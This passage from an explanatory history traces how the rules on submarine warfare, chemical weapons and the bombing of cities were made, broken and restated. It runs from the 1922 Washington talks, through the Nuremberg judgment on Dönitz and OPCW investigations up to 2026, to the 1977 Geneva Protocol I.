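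The head of the Italian delegation, Senator Schanzer, thought it would be useful to define a merchant ship. Root replied that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only confuse it. He had also wanted a simple rule for gas, but for merchant ships simplicity was a serious problem, because the text did not settle whether a freighter kept its protection if it carried a gun, sailed under naval escort and reported submarines by radio. Such a freighter looks like a merchant ship but is also helping to fight the war.

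After the Washington treaty failed, the naval powers put its submarine rules into Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 but dropped the threat of trial for piracy. That treaty ended in 1936, but the governments kept Article 22 in force "without limitation of time" through a separate document, usually called the London Protocol, which Germany also accepted. The submarine rule now had a stronger legal basis than the gas ban, because its text described it as established international law and the United States had joined it.

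### Seven weeks in 1939

When the war began, the German navy's prize rules for submarine commanders included the London Protocol. But on the first day, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning. The submarine's captain apparently mistook the liner for an armed auxiliary cruiser, but the British government concluded that unrestricted submarine warfare had begun.

According to Mallison and Mallison, a British handbook issued to merchant captains in 1938 permitted them to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking without warning, and they were told in later instructions that it had. According to the judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, reproduced by the French history site PHDN, Britain then armed its merchant ships, put many under armed escort and ordered them to report the position of any submarine they sighted, and on 1 October the Admiralty announced that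 it had told them to ram submarines if they could.

Germany widened its orders in parallel. It told submarines to attack merchant ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop or used their radios. From 21 September they could attack any ship, including neutral ones, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel. On 17 October Germany ordered them to sink every enemy merchant ship without warning, on the ground that resistance was to be expected.

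Neutral shipping lost its protection over the next three months. Germany warned in November that it could no longer guarantee the safety of neutral ships around Britain and France, and in early January it authorised unrestricted attacks in parts of the North Sea. An order of 18 January 1940 let submarines sink ships without warning near enemy coasts wherever the navy could pretend that a mine had sunk them. The order exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. The pretence suggests that the German command still saw a disadvantage in openly breaking the rule, and the exemptions show which governments it most wanted to avoid provoking.

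Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Chief of Naval Operations secretly ordered the Pacific Fleet to wage unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. He can hardly have been responding to a Japanese campaign against merchant ships, because there had been no time for one. In 1922 an advisory committee to the American delegation had predicted that the people's "spirit of fair play" would bring down any administration that waged such warfare, but that did not happen.

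Mallison and Mallison concede that a secret order could not warn neutrals to keep away, but this troubles them little because almost the only neutral ships in the Pacific were Soviet vessels sailing between Siberia and North America. They also argue that merchant ships on every side had become part of the naval war effort, which made them warships in function and lawful targets, so sinking them did not break the rule. The argument has some force for an armed ship in convoy. But by their account only the few ships carrying goods between neutral countries were still immune, so the rule no longer protected most of the merchant crews it was written to save.

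The American record suggests that legal obligation does not determine whether a country observes wartime restraints. The United States at once dropped the submarine rule, which it had accepted, but observed the gas ban throughout the war without having accepted it.

The two rules seem to have fared differently because preparing for the enemy to cheat undermined the submarine rule but not the gas rule. An army could issue gas masks and store gas shells without giving the enemy an excuse to use gas. But when Britain armed its merchant ships against unlawful attack, it made lawful capture far more dangerous for submarines and gave Germany a reason to shoot first. Britain and Japan also depended on imports, so a navy that obeyed the submarine rule and stopped to look after crews would have given up most of what its submarines could achieve.

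### Dönitz at Nuremberg

Admiral Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines and, from 1943, its whole navy. After the war the Allies charged him with planning aggressive war, waging it, and committing war crimes, including unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the London Protocol. At his trial, judges from four of the victorious powers had to decide whether a rule that both sides had broken was still law.

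The Nuremberg tribunal was not prepared to find Dönitz guilty "in the actual circumstances of this case" over the sinking of armed British merchant ships, but it did find a breach over the sinking of neutral ships. The judges reasoned that the governments that wrote the rules of 1922, 1930 and 1936 had known about the German zones of the First World War and had made no exception for them. Mallison and Mallison answer that the silence could just as well mean that governments accepted the zones. They also think the result unworkable, because neutral ships often sailed in the same convoys as British ones and a submarine commander could not tell them apart. They are right about the convoys, but the tribunal has the better argument about the silence, since the rule protects merchant ships in general terms and lists its own exceptions.

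The judges also held Dönitz responsible for forbidding rescues. His best-known order followed the sinking of the troopship *Laconia* in September 1942. The captain of the submarine that sank it discovered that the ship had been carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners, radioed for help in plain language and promised not to attack any ship that came. Dönitz sent other submarines to join him. An American bomber then attacked the first submarine while it was towing lifeboats and displaying a red cross. Dönitz responded by ordering his crews to stop rescuing survivors, except those whose statements would be useful. Mallison and Mallison consider the bombing a war crime on its face, and no one stood trial for it.

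The prosecution claimed that Dönitz had ordered his men to kill survivors. In the passage quoted by PHDN, the tribunal found insufficient evidence for this, although it thought his orders were ambiguous and deserved "the strongest censure". It did find that he had broken the duty to rescue. His lawyers argued that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous and that the submarine's safety came first. The judges accepted that this might be so, but held that a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let their ship "pass harmless before his periscope", a rule that would have ended the submarine campaign in most of the Atlantic.

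Although the tribunal found that Dönitz had committed these breaches of submarine law, it did not base his sentence on them. As reasons, it cited a British order, announced in May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison, a sentence that, according to Mallison and Mallison, rested only on his conviction for waging aggressive war.

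The tribunal did not rule that Allied conduct had made German conduct lawful. CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, a modern naval commentary, still draws on the judgment as a source for the duty towards the crews of sunken merchant ships. The tribunal preserved the rule in law when it was closest to lapsing, after years of deliberate and widespread breaches by both sides. But a commander reading the judgment in 1946 could have concluded that he would not be punished for breaking the rule if his enemy had done the same.

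### Iraq and the second repair of the gas ban

The gas ban failed again after 1945, in much the same way as before the war. Egyptian aircraft used gas in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s against people who had no gas of their own, and Egypt faced few consequences. From 1983 Iraq used mustard agent and then nerve agents against Iranian troops, in what became the largest chemical campaign since the First World War. Iraq and Iran were both parties to the Protocol, but Iran had no gas to reply with in the early years, and several powerful governments were helping Iraq. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of people. Most were Iraq's own citizens, whom the Protocol, as a contract between states, did not clearly protect.

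The Protocol had set up no investigating body, so the UN Secretary-General sent experts to the region several times from 1984, and they confirmed the use of chemical weapons. In 1987 the UN began to turn these improvised missions into a permanent mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks. Zanders notes that the Protocol supplied the mechanism's legal basis, a use its drafters had not planned. The mechanism could establish facts, but it could not punish offenders or force a government to admit investigators. The chemical attack on Halabja came only months after the UN General Assembly had endorsed the mechanism.

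In January 1989 governments met in Paris to discuss the use of chemical weapons. According to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, they reaffirmed the 1925 prohibitions and called on the remaining states to join. The final declaration did not name Iraq, and the conference created no new duty or body. This seems a weak response to Iraq's deliberate and repeated breaches, but without some general condemnation, other governments could have taken those breaches as evidence that the rule had lapsed. The meeting also helped advance negotiations on a much more ambitious treaty.

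That treaty was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997. It changed the ban in several ways:

- **Retaliation.** Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. Unlike a party to the contract of 1925, as Zanders points out, a member may not reply with gas even after a gas attack.
- **Possession.** The Convention bans development, production and stockpiling as well as use, and requires members to destroy what they have.
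- **Definition.** The Convention gets round the problem that defeated the export ban of 1925 by looking at purpose, so chlorine is lawful in a waterworks and becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb.
- **Tear gas.** Members may not use riot-control agents as a method of warfare. This ended the old argument about the words "other gases", at least between members.
- **Inspection.** Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors check them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another.

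The Convention also applies to civil wars, which NTI says the Protocol implicitly left out. Most states that had reserved a right to retaliate under the Protocol have withdrawn those reservations, according to Zanders. NTI still listed China, India and the United States among those that had not, but all three belong to the Convention, which forbids such retaliation.

The Convention required its members to give up the means of retaliating in kind, which was a considerable gamble because the threat of retaliation had probably protected the main powers in the Second World War. Members largely complied, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles. The weakness is that a member could keep stockpiles it had not declared.

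### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. Under pressure from Washington and Moscow, Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to hand over its chemical weapons for destruction, but it kept using gas. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, a joint UN and OPCW inquiry found that government forces had used sarin in April 2017 and chlorine repeatedly, and it blamed Islamic State militants for using mustard agent.

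Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed the continuation of that inquiry. The other members of the Convention got around the veto in 2018 by voting to give the OPCW its own team for identifying perpetrators. The Protocol had no comparable team, and neither did the 1987 mechanism, which was meant to establish whether an attack had taken place.

The team's fifth report, published in January (OPCW, 2026), covers an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, when government forces were trying to stop an opposition advance towards the city of Hama. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. The cylinder burst, and the chlorine injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more. The investigators had 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. They also examined the remains of the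 cylinder, including its corrosion and brass valve, and considered whether somebody could have staged the scene.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", lower than a criminal court would require. The team cannot convict anyone or formally rule that a state has broken the Convention. Within those limits, its conclusions are about as firm as findings on a secret air attack can be. SNHR, a Syrian human-rights monitoring group, counts six attacks that the five reports attribute to Assad's forces: three at Latamneh in March 2017 and one each at Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita.

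The investigators worked without Syrian help until Assad fled in December 2024. The new government was the first to give them full access to the country and to official documents. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that dozens of undeclared chemical weapons had turned up in Syria, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The discovery shows how much a determined government can hide from inspectors, who had spent more than a decade checking Syria's declaration.

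Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect ever to produce a completely accurate list of what Assad left behind (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Israeli air strikes had complicated the search, and the OPCW evacuated its team in March because of the wider fighting in the region. Money is also short because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

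Syria did face a penalty for its breaches, though a small one. The Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. They restored those rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported. No court has yet convicted any of the commanders the team identified.

### Ukraine, Yemen and Sudan

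Investigators have established less about the wars now under way. In Ukraine, the firmest finding concerns tear gas. OPCW (2025) confirmed the presence of CS, a common riot-control agent, in connection with three alleged attacks in the Dnipropetrovsk region in October 2024. In November 2026, the OPCW confirmed that its approved laboratories had also found CS in samples from a trench where Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a gas grenade in September 2024.

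The laboratories identified the chemical, but the claim that Russian forces used it comes from Ukraine's own investigation, carried out with OPCW assistance. The Associated Press described it as the first inquiry to link the gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Russia's envoy to the OPCW replied that the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). The OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. This supports the integrity of the samples, but it is not an OPCW finding about who dropped the grenade.

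Ukraine also says it has documented more than 14,000 cases in which Russian forces used riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals since 2022. Nobody outside the Ukrainian government has checked most of them. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, describes Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then fire on them. If they do, defenders of tear gas can't argue that this use spares lives. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW's members to have the perpetrators identified.

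Each side also accuses the other of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The United States accused Russia of using it in 2024, and the Kremlin called the accusation baseless. Russia alleges that Ukrainian forces used it in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to the Russian state media report *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026). The OPCW has not attributed any use of chloropicrin to either army.

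The claim from Yemen is newer and less well supported. Government forces said in October 2026 that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country's north, had used toxic substances in Taiz. The government forces reported suffocation and loss of consciousness among civilians. The National's *Yemen investigating 'toxic substances' allegedly used by Houthis in Taiz* (2026) describes an investigation by the Yemeni authorities, who are one side in the war.

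There is much more evidence about Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. In May 2025 the United States imposed sanctions over the army's alleged use of chemical weapons in 2024 (Kagonye, *Sudan war*). In September 2026 *The New York Times* described documents, photographs and intercepted messages about a secret unit that made chlorine munitions. *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (2026), a summary of that investigation, adds that some of the chlorine reportedly came from a civilian water-treatment plant. *The Washington Post* reported that separate material from Middle Eastern security officials pointed to 290 chemical munitions. Both newspapers consulted experts who found the evidence credible but wanted checks on the ground. Sudan's army calls the allegations baseless.

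A group of former OPCW officials tested part of the story by interviewing eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), which carries reporting by Inter Press Service. Two of the witnesses, interviewed separately, described a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili oil refinery north of Khartoum in September 2024, when the Rapid Support Forces held it. They reported barrel-like objects, strange smells and about 20 workers who then struggled to breathe. The former officials judged the accounts credible and consistent with exposure to an irritant or hazardous chemical, but they could not identify the substance and did not conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

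Sudan sat on the OPCW's Executive Council, the body examining these allegations, while they accumulated. In November 2026 the Convention's members approved a new group of African states for the term beginning in May 2027, and Sudan was not among them. The former officials want the OPCW and its members to open an investigation. Investigators would need access to the refinery, any remains of the barrels and the records of the clinic that treated the workers, if those records still exist.

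## Why did limits on bombing cities take until 1977?

By 1939 governments had treaties on gas and submarines, but for the bombing of cities they had only one sentence written with artillery in mind, some unratified draft rules, and a few public declarations. Air forces stretched these limits and then abandoned them in less than three years of war. States did not agree on a treaty that restricted bombing until 1977, thirty-two years after the war ended.

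### What limited bombing before 1939

Article 25 of the Hague regulations on land war, a rule about artillery, forbade armies to bombard undefended towns, villages and dwellings. In 1907 delegates added the words "by whatever means", which extended the rule to aircraft. They also renewed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but only until a third peace conference, which never met.

Asking whether a town was undefended made sense for an army on foot, which had no reason to shell a place it could walk into. It made less sense for bomber crews, who could not occupy a town, or for an arms factory two hundred miles behind the front. Lawyers disagreed about what "undefended" meant in air attacks. As von Bernstorff and Mensching (2023) record in *The dark legacy of Nuremberg*, a British manual defined a defended place as one that held troops or could otherwise resist. The American jurist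 James Garner thought a town counted as defended only if it had anti-aircraft guns and fired them.

Jurists from six countries met at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23 and proposed a different test. The Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), which also cover air warfare, allowed aircraft to bomb only military objectives. The jurists listed these as armed forces, military works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines in military use. They banned bombing to terrorise civilians. They also banned any bombardment of cities away from the land fighting, and crews could not attack a factory if doing so meant bombing the population indiscriminately. A state whose forces broke these rules would have to pay compensation.

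No government ratified the draft. In 1930 a British air minister told Parliament that not all the powers concerned had agreed to it (Hansard, 1930).

Some governments also wanted to go on bombing their colonies. *Governing from Above* (Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira, 2020), a history of air bombing and the law, describes France's bombardment of Damascus in 1925 during a Syrian revolt. The League of Nations commission that supervised French rule in Syria found no "reprehensible excesses". At the disarmament conference of 1932–34, Britain insisted on keeping aircraft for police work in "outlying regions", which *Governing from Above* treats as the final blow to a treaty against bombers. That seems too strong, since Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, but the British demand certainly made a ban harder to reach.

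The bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities revived the debate over limits on bombing. On 21 June 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that three principles of international law applied to air warfare. Forces must not deliberately attack civilians, must aim only at military objectives they can identify, and must take reasonable care not to bomb civilians nearby. He openly acknowledged the difficulties, according to Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention*, a historian's account of the debate. He asked whether a church became a military objective when a division put its headquarters there. He also doubted that anyone could say where reasonable care ended when aircraft flew at 300 miles an hour and released their bombs miles from the target.

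That September the League Assembly, with 49 states represented, adopted the same three principles. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938) said the proposals had little more than "a melancholy academic interest", because they would help only if they were practicable and governments trusted each other to keep them. In January 1939 the League Council condemned certain air attacks in Spain as contrary to international law, according to *League Resolutions*, a press report from Geneva.

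Britain had privately considered going much further. In July 1938 it set up a committee under William Malkin, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, partly because the German air force was then stronger. The committee proposed that aircraft should bomb targets on land only within ten miles of the attacker's own forces, or within fifty miles if the targets were troops, ammunition dumps or supply columns. This would have outlawed strategic bombing, meaning attacks on industry and cities far behind the front. The government had dropped the plan by January 1939, and Bomber Command was planning a force for use only at night. In March R. A. Butler, a Foreign Office minister, still assured the Commons that practical steps were "now under consideration" (Hansard, 1939).

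### Was any of it binding?

Arthur Harris, who ran Britain's bombing campaign from 1942, wrote afterwards that there was "no international law at all" on the use of aircraft in war. In *Air War and the Law of War* (1990), the US Army lawyer Parks concludes that Harris was more right than wrong. In the four decades before the war, states had plenty of warning about air attack but failed to agree on practical limits. Parks adds that nobody had yet thought of proportionality as a limit on bombing. He overstates this, because the 1923 draft rules allowed the bombing of towns near the front only if the enemy troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

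The opposing view relies on customary law. According to the introductory note in lagen.nu, the 1923 rules never became binding but largely matched customary rules already in force on land and at sea. Von Bernstorff and Mensching argue that the law before 1939 was restrictive and that the war and its aftermath destroyed it. They can cite Chamberlain, who called deliberate attacks on civilians "undoubtedly a violation of international law".

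On deliberate attacks, the second view is stronger. British officials held it even during the war. When orders called for attacks on "industrial populations", they wrote "industrial centres" in official communications, because they recognised that the first phrase described something contrary to international law. Parks has the better case on nearly everything else. States had not agreed on what counted as a military objective, or on how many civilians an attack on one could lawfully kill. The air forces made most of their early changes on these unsettled questions.

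### From factories to whole cities

Britain and Germany both entered the war with instructions that restricted bombing. In September 1938 the Air Ministry had told Bomber Command to attack at first only targets that were military "on the narrowest interpretation of the term". On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, and they agreed.

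Neither side expected the restraint to last. The head of the Royal Air Force wrote that Britain "obviously cannot be the first to take the gloves off". Hitler told his commanders in October that he would promise to follow the rules but attack open cities anyway. By then German aircraft had bombed Warsaw, and on 15 October a British air marshal argued that German conduct in Poland had released Britain from its promises and that British action was now "governed entirely by expediency".

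German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940 and began their long campaign against London in September. That year the British government loosened its limits on bombing in stages. It first let crews attack military objectives "in the widest sense" and accepted that some civilians would die. In October it made the morale of the German people a target and told Bomber Command to attack oil plants and cause heavy destruction in large towns.

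Britain bombed whole districts partly because its bombers kept missing their targets. An official study in August 1941, the Butt Report, found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. But planners chose working-class districts because they had noticed from German raids on Britain that killing workers or destroying their homes reduced output more than hitting factories did. A month before the Butt Report, Bomber Command had already concluded that it could get satisfactory results only through heavy and continuous attacks on "large working class and industrial areas".

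On 14 February 1942 a new directive told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, "in particular the industrial workers". The next day Charles Portal, by then head of the air force, clarified that the aiming points were to be the built-up areas, "not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". In November he said he hoped to destroy six million homes, make 25 million people homeless and kill 900,000 over the following two years.

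The government did not tell the public this. In October 1943 Harris asked the Air Ministry to stop claiming that his crews were hitting precise military targets and to admit that they were killing workers, but the ministry refused.

James Spaight, a former Air Ministry official who wrote more than anyone on the law of air war, worked out a legal defence of area bombing. He still accepted the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but he divided civilians into those who deserved protection and those who made or moved weapons, whom he placed closer to soldiers. Several French, American and German jurists had made similar arguments. Spaight reasoned that if a belligerent could destroy an arms centre only by bombing the whole area, then doing so was lawful. The obvious flaw is that this allows a force to destroy more the worse its aim is. The argument also justifies killing the workers'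 children only by treating their deaths as incidental, although Portal's directive made their homes the aiming point.

American commanders got much the same result, although they never said they were targeting workers and, in Europe, usually bombed by day and aimed at particular plants. By 1943 their crews were often bombing cities through cloud, and their planners assumed that almost any city of more than 50,000 people contained something worth hitting.

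In late July 1943 British and American bombers repeatedly attacked Hamburg, which British planners had listed as an outstanding target for fire. On the night of the 27th, 729 British aircraft dropped about 1,200 tons of incendiaries on crowded working-class districts in hot, dry weather. The fires merged into a firestorm with winds strong enough to uproot trees, and people sheltering in cellars died from heat and gas. The raids killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people, and about 900,000 left the city.

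The death toll at Dresden, which the Allies bombed in February 1945, has caused more argument. David Irving's 1963 book put it at more than 135,000. Parks points out that Irving cut this to 25,000 in a letter to *The Times* three years later, and that other historians kept printing the old number. In 2010, a commission of historians appointed by the city concluded that at most 25,000 people had died. The raid caused an outcry in Parliament and the foreign press, and Churchill suggested reviewing raids that he wrote were meant only to spread more terror, "though under other pretexts".

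American bombers burned out much of eastern Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945. Estimates of the dead range from about 80,000 to just over 100,000, so it was probably the deadliest air raid of the war before Hiroshima. American bombers then attacked dozens of other Japanese cities and dropped the two atomic bombs in August.

The national totals are even less certain. Parks collects estimates for Germany that range from about 250,000, which covers only the two years to January 1945, to 635,000. An American survey put civilian deaths in Japan at 338,000. In Britain, German bombs, missiles and long-range guns killed 60,595 people. Allied bombing also killed at least 60,000 Italians and more than 53,000 French civilians. Parks would leave workers who died inside a munitions plant out of the count of civilian casualties, a position the ICRC rejects today. The legal dispute over who was a civilian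 therefore affects the recorded number of civilian deaths, although Parks thinks only slightly.

### Silence at Nuremberg and Tokyo

The Allies signed the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal on 8 August 1945, two days after Hiroshima. It listed the "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages" among war crimes, so the prosecutors had a basis for charging German leaders over the bombing of Warsaw, Rotterdam or Belgrade, but they brought no charge over the conduct of the air war. Telford Taylor, the American who ran the later Nuremberg trials, explained in his final report that all sides had bombed cities and that the ruins in Germany and Japan were the result of deliberate policy.

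The subject came up anyway when a prosecutor asked General Alfred Jodl how many civilians had died in the bombing of Belgrade. Jodl answered that it was surely only a tenth of the number killed in Dresden, "when you had already won the war".

Prosecutors at the Tokyo trial charged Japanese leaders with executing captured Allied airmen, but not with bombing Chinese cities. The Indian judge, Radhabinod Pal, who dissented from the whole judgment, wrote that the real horror of air warfare was the bombing, not the ruthless killing of a few captured airmen.

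Von Bernstorff and Mensching think this silence did lasting damage. They call it "judicial desuetudo", in which a court helps to end a rule by failing to enforce it after massive violations. Changes to a leading textbook, Oppenheim's *International Law*, support their view. The 1944 edition treated indiscriminate bombing of non-combatants as a war crime. In the 1952 edition, the editor, Hersch Lauterpacht, limited the rule to indiscriminate bombing "directed primarily against" non-combatants to spread terror or for similar reasons. On Spaight's reasoning, the attacks on Hamburg's workers might not have been a crime under the 1952 version.

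The word "desuetudo" may still be too strong. Judges can only decide the charges before them, and declining to prosecute is not a ruling that an act was lawful. Lauterpacht wrote in 1952 that the ban on pure terror bombing had to remain absolute as long as there was any law of war. The silence seems to have weakened the law's outer limits, which were already vague, more than its core. But it also left the bombing rules without the help that the Dönitz judgment gave the submarine rule by restating it.

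### Two refusals in 1949

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts set up by the United Nations to codify international law, considered at its first session in the spring of 1949 whether to study the laws of war. Some members argued that states had outlawed war through the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and the UN Charter, so "the regulation of its conduct had ceased to be relevant". The majority's objection was more political. If the commission began with the laws of war, the public might conclude that it had little faith in the UN's ability to keep the peace. Norway's delegates had made almost the same objection to a gas treaty in the 1920s.

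Meanwhile, delegates from 59 states were in Geneva writing new conventions to protect the victims of war. The convention on civilians mainly protects people "in the hands of" a foreign enemy, such as the inhabitants of occupied territory. A family in a city under air attack is normally in the hands of its own government, so the main protections do not apply to it. The convention allows for safety zones and protects hospitals, but it sets no general limit on bombing.

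The gap was deliberate. Jean Pictet of the ICRC, one of the main figures behind the new conventions, wanted a separate resolution against "blind weapons", including atomic bombs and carpet bombing. The head of the ICRC's own legal division blocked it, fearing it would antagonise the British and Americans and cause the whole convention to fail.

The Soviet Union, which joined the negotiations late, proposed making the extermination of civilian populations a crime, and Romania asked why the conference should hesitate to change the rules of war. American and British officials saw this as an attempt to ban the atomic bomb, which only the United States then possessed. The American delegate replied that the conference had not been called to negotiate disarmament or "to re-write the Hague Convention". The delegates eventually adopted a ban on extermination, but again only for people in the enemy's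 hands, so it did not protect civilians from enemy bombing.

The Soviet proposal was partly propaganda meant to embarrass Moscow's rivals, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb seventeen days after the conventions were signed. But the proposal was the only serious attempt at the conference to address the bombing of cities such as Hamburg and Tokyo. The historian Geoffrey Best points out that Germany and Japan, the countries that had suffered most from bombing, were not there to put their case. Britain, France and the Netherlands were also fighting colonial wars, or about to, and had reasons to avoid limits on their air forces.

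### The draft that nobody wanted

The ICRC tried again by itself. In 1956 it finished draft rules to limit the dangers to civilians in wartime, and in 1957 it presented them to an international Red Cross conference in New Delhi. The draft contained essentially the same ban on area bombardment that states accepted in 1977.

The ICRC's draft also forbade weapons whose harmful effects could spread beyond the user's control, including radioactive agents. Governments that relied on nuclear weapons could not accept this. The conference passed the draft on to governments, and almost none of them responded. According to the United Nations history, no action followed and states shelved the revision of the law for some years. The ICRC had combined a rule that states might eventually accept with one that the nuclear powers never would, and the second rule caused both to fail.

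### Algeria, Tehran and Vietnam

Most of the colonies in Asia and Africa became independent between 1945 and 1965 and joined the United Nations. Several of the new governments came from movements that European aircraft had bombed. On 8 February 1958, for example, the French air force attacked the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, from which Algerian fighters had shot at a French plane. The raid killed about seventy civilians, including dozens of schoolchildren. It led Britain and the United States to mediate and contributed to the fall of the French government. The Algerian independence movement also used the Geneva Conventions effectively in its publicity, which showed other movements that they could use the laws of war to embarrass a stronger enemy.

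The ICRC returned to the subject more cautiously. In 1965 a Red Cross conference in Vienna passed a resolution stating four principles: the permissible means of injuring an enemy are limited, attacks on civilians as such are forbidden, forces must distinguish fighters from civilians and spare the civilians as far as possible, and the general law of war applies to nuclear weapons. The ICRC followed this with a memorandum to governments in May 1967.

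In April and May 1968, 84 states met in Tehran for a UN conference on human rights. The American bombing of Vietnam was then at its height, and the delegates listed napalm bombing among the practices that eroded human rights. They asked the General Assembly to have the Secretary-General study whether the world needed new humanitarian conventions. That December the Assembly agreed in Resolution 2444, which also affirmed the first three Vienna principles but left out the fourth, on nuclear weapons.

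The resolution committed the UN to the subject nineteen years after the International Law Commission had turned it down, although it did not create a treaty obligation and its principles were hardly more precise than Chamberlain's. The Secretary-General produced three reports between 1969 and 1971.

The Vietnam War kept up the pressure for limits on bombing. The United States dropped more bombs on Indochina than it had in all of the Second World War. A Cornell University study, *The Air War in Indochina*, concluded in 1972 that air warfare remained "almost totally unregulated". That December, American bombers dropped more than 15,000 tons on North Vietnam in eleven days of raids and killed 1,318 civilians in Hanoi. This was about a thirtieth of Hamburg's death toll, partly because the authorities had evacuated much of Hanoi. Even so, *The Washington Post* called the campaign the most savage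 and senseless act of war that one people had ever inflicted on another in so short a time. The reaction suggests that many people in the West had stopped accepting the bombing of cities as normal years before any treaty restricted it.

The gap in the law also made the ICRC's ordinary work harder. When its delegates asked for decent treatment of captured airmen, people sometimes asked why they should show consideration to men who had bombed their wives and children. The delegates had no good answer, because there was no clear rule that the airmen's side had to obey.

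### Four sessions in Geneva

The ICRC invited only about forty governments to send experts to a first meeting in 1971 and, after complaints, opened a second in 1972 to every party to the Geneva Conventions. It then drafted two treaties, one for wars between states and one for civil wars, and in 1974 Switzerland called a diplomatic conference to negotiate them. The conference met four times over four years, whereas the 1949 conference had needed four months. *The 1977 Protocols* (Kosirnik 1997), a retrospective by an ICRC lawyer, attributes the difference to the politics of the 1970s, when the Cold War blocs were in open confrontation and the newly independent countries were challenging rules they had not written. The 1949 conference had also left out the most delicate subject.

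The first session, in early 1974, brought together more than 120 states and eleven national liberation movements. Delegates spent about four weeks deciding who could take part. The liberation movements won the right to speak but not to vote. The conference refused by a single vote to invite the Vietcong's provisional government. A committee then voted 70 to 21 to treat wars against colonial rule, foreign occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts. Some Western delegations considered leaving.

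They stayed, partly because most of the colonial wars were over and the new clause would affect few places. George Aldrich, who led the American delegation, later recalled that his government had approached the talks "as more of a hazard than an opportunity". The newly independent states generally wanted the tightest limits on air power, or a ban on bombing, while Western governments wanted rules that their air forces could accept.

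Delegates worked through most of the bombing rules in 1974 and 1975. They agreed on the basic duty of distinction in the first session. Only France voiced unease, because it thought the article might restrict how a country defended itself against an invader. Defining a military objective was much harder. France proposed to include anything that contributed "directly or indirectly" to an enemy's military potential, which could have covered most of an industrial economy. Socialist and Arab states preferred to list the civilian objects that no one was allowed to attack. North Vietnam wanted to deny prisoner-of-war status to airmen who had bombed civilians, but the conference did not accept this.

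The third session, in 1976, and the fourth, in the spring of 1977, dealt largely with other disputes. The status of guerrilla fighters took all four sessions to settle, and in the last weeks delegates cut the treaty on civil wars by about half. The conference adopted both treaties by consensus on 8 June 1977. Article 51 of Protocol I, the first treaty, contains the ban on area bombardment and the rule of proportionality.

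The conference's official purpose was the "reaffirmation and development" of humanitarian law. Its organisers chose "reaffirmation" because they feared that announcing a revision might weaken the existing Geneva Conventions by implying they were out of date. The word also let them present the rules as existing law, as the drafters of the 1925 gas ban had done.

Calling the bombing rules a "reaffirmation" was also diplomatically convenient. It let delegates in Geneva avoid deciding whether the ban on area bombardment was new or whether Britain and the United States had broken the law on a vast scale between 1942 and 1945. The delegates codified the principle of distinction between civilian and military targets for the first time, while describing it as already accepted. Most governments had accepted its narrow form, a ban on deliberate attacks on civilians, since at least 1938.

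### Weighing the explanations

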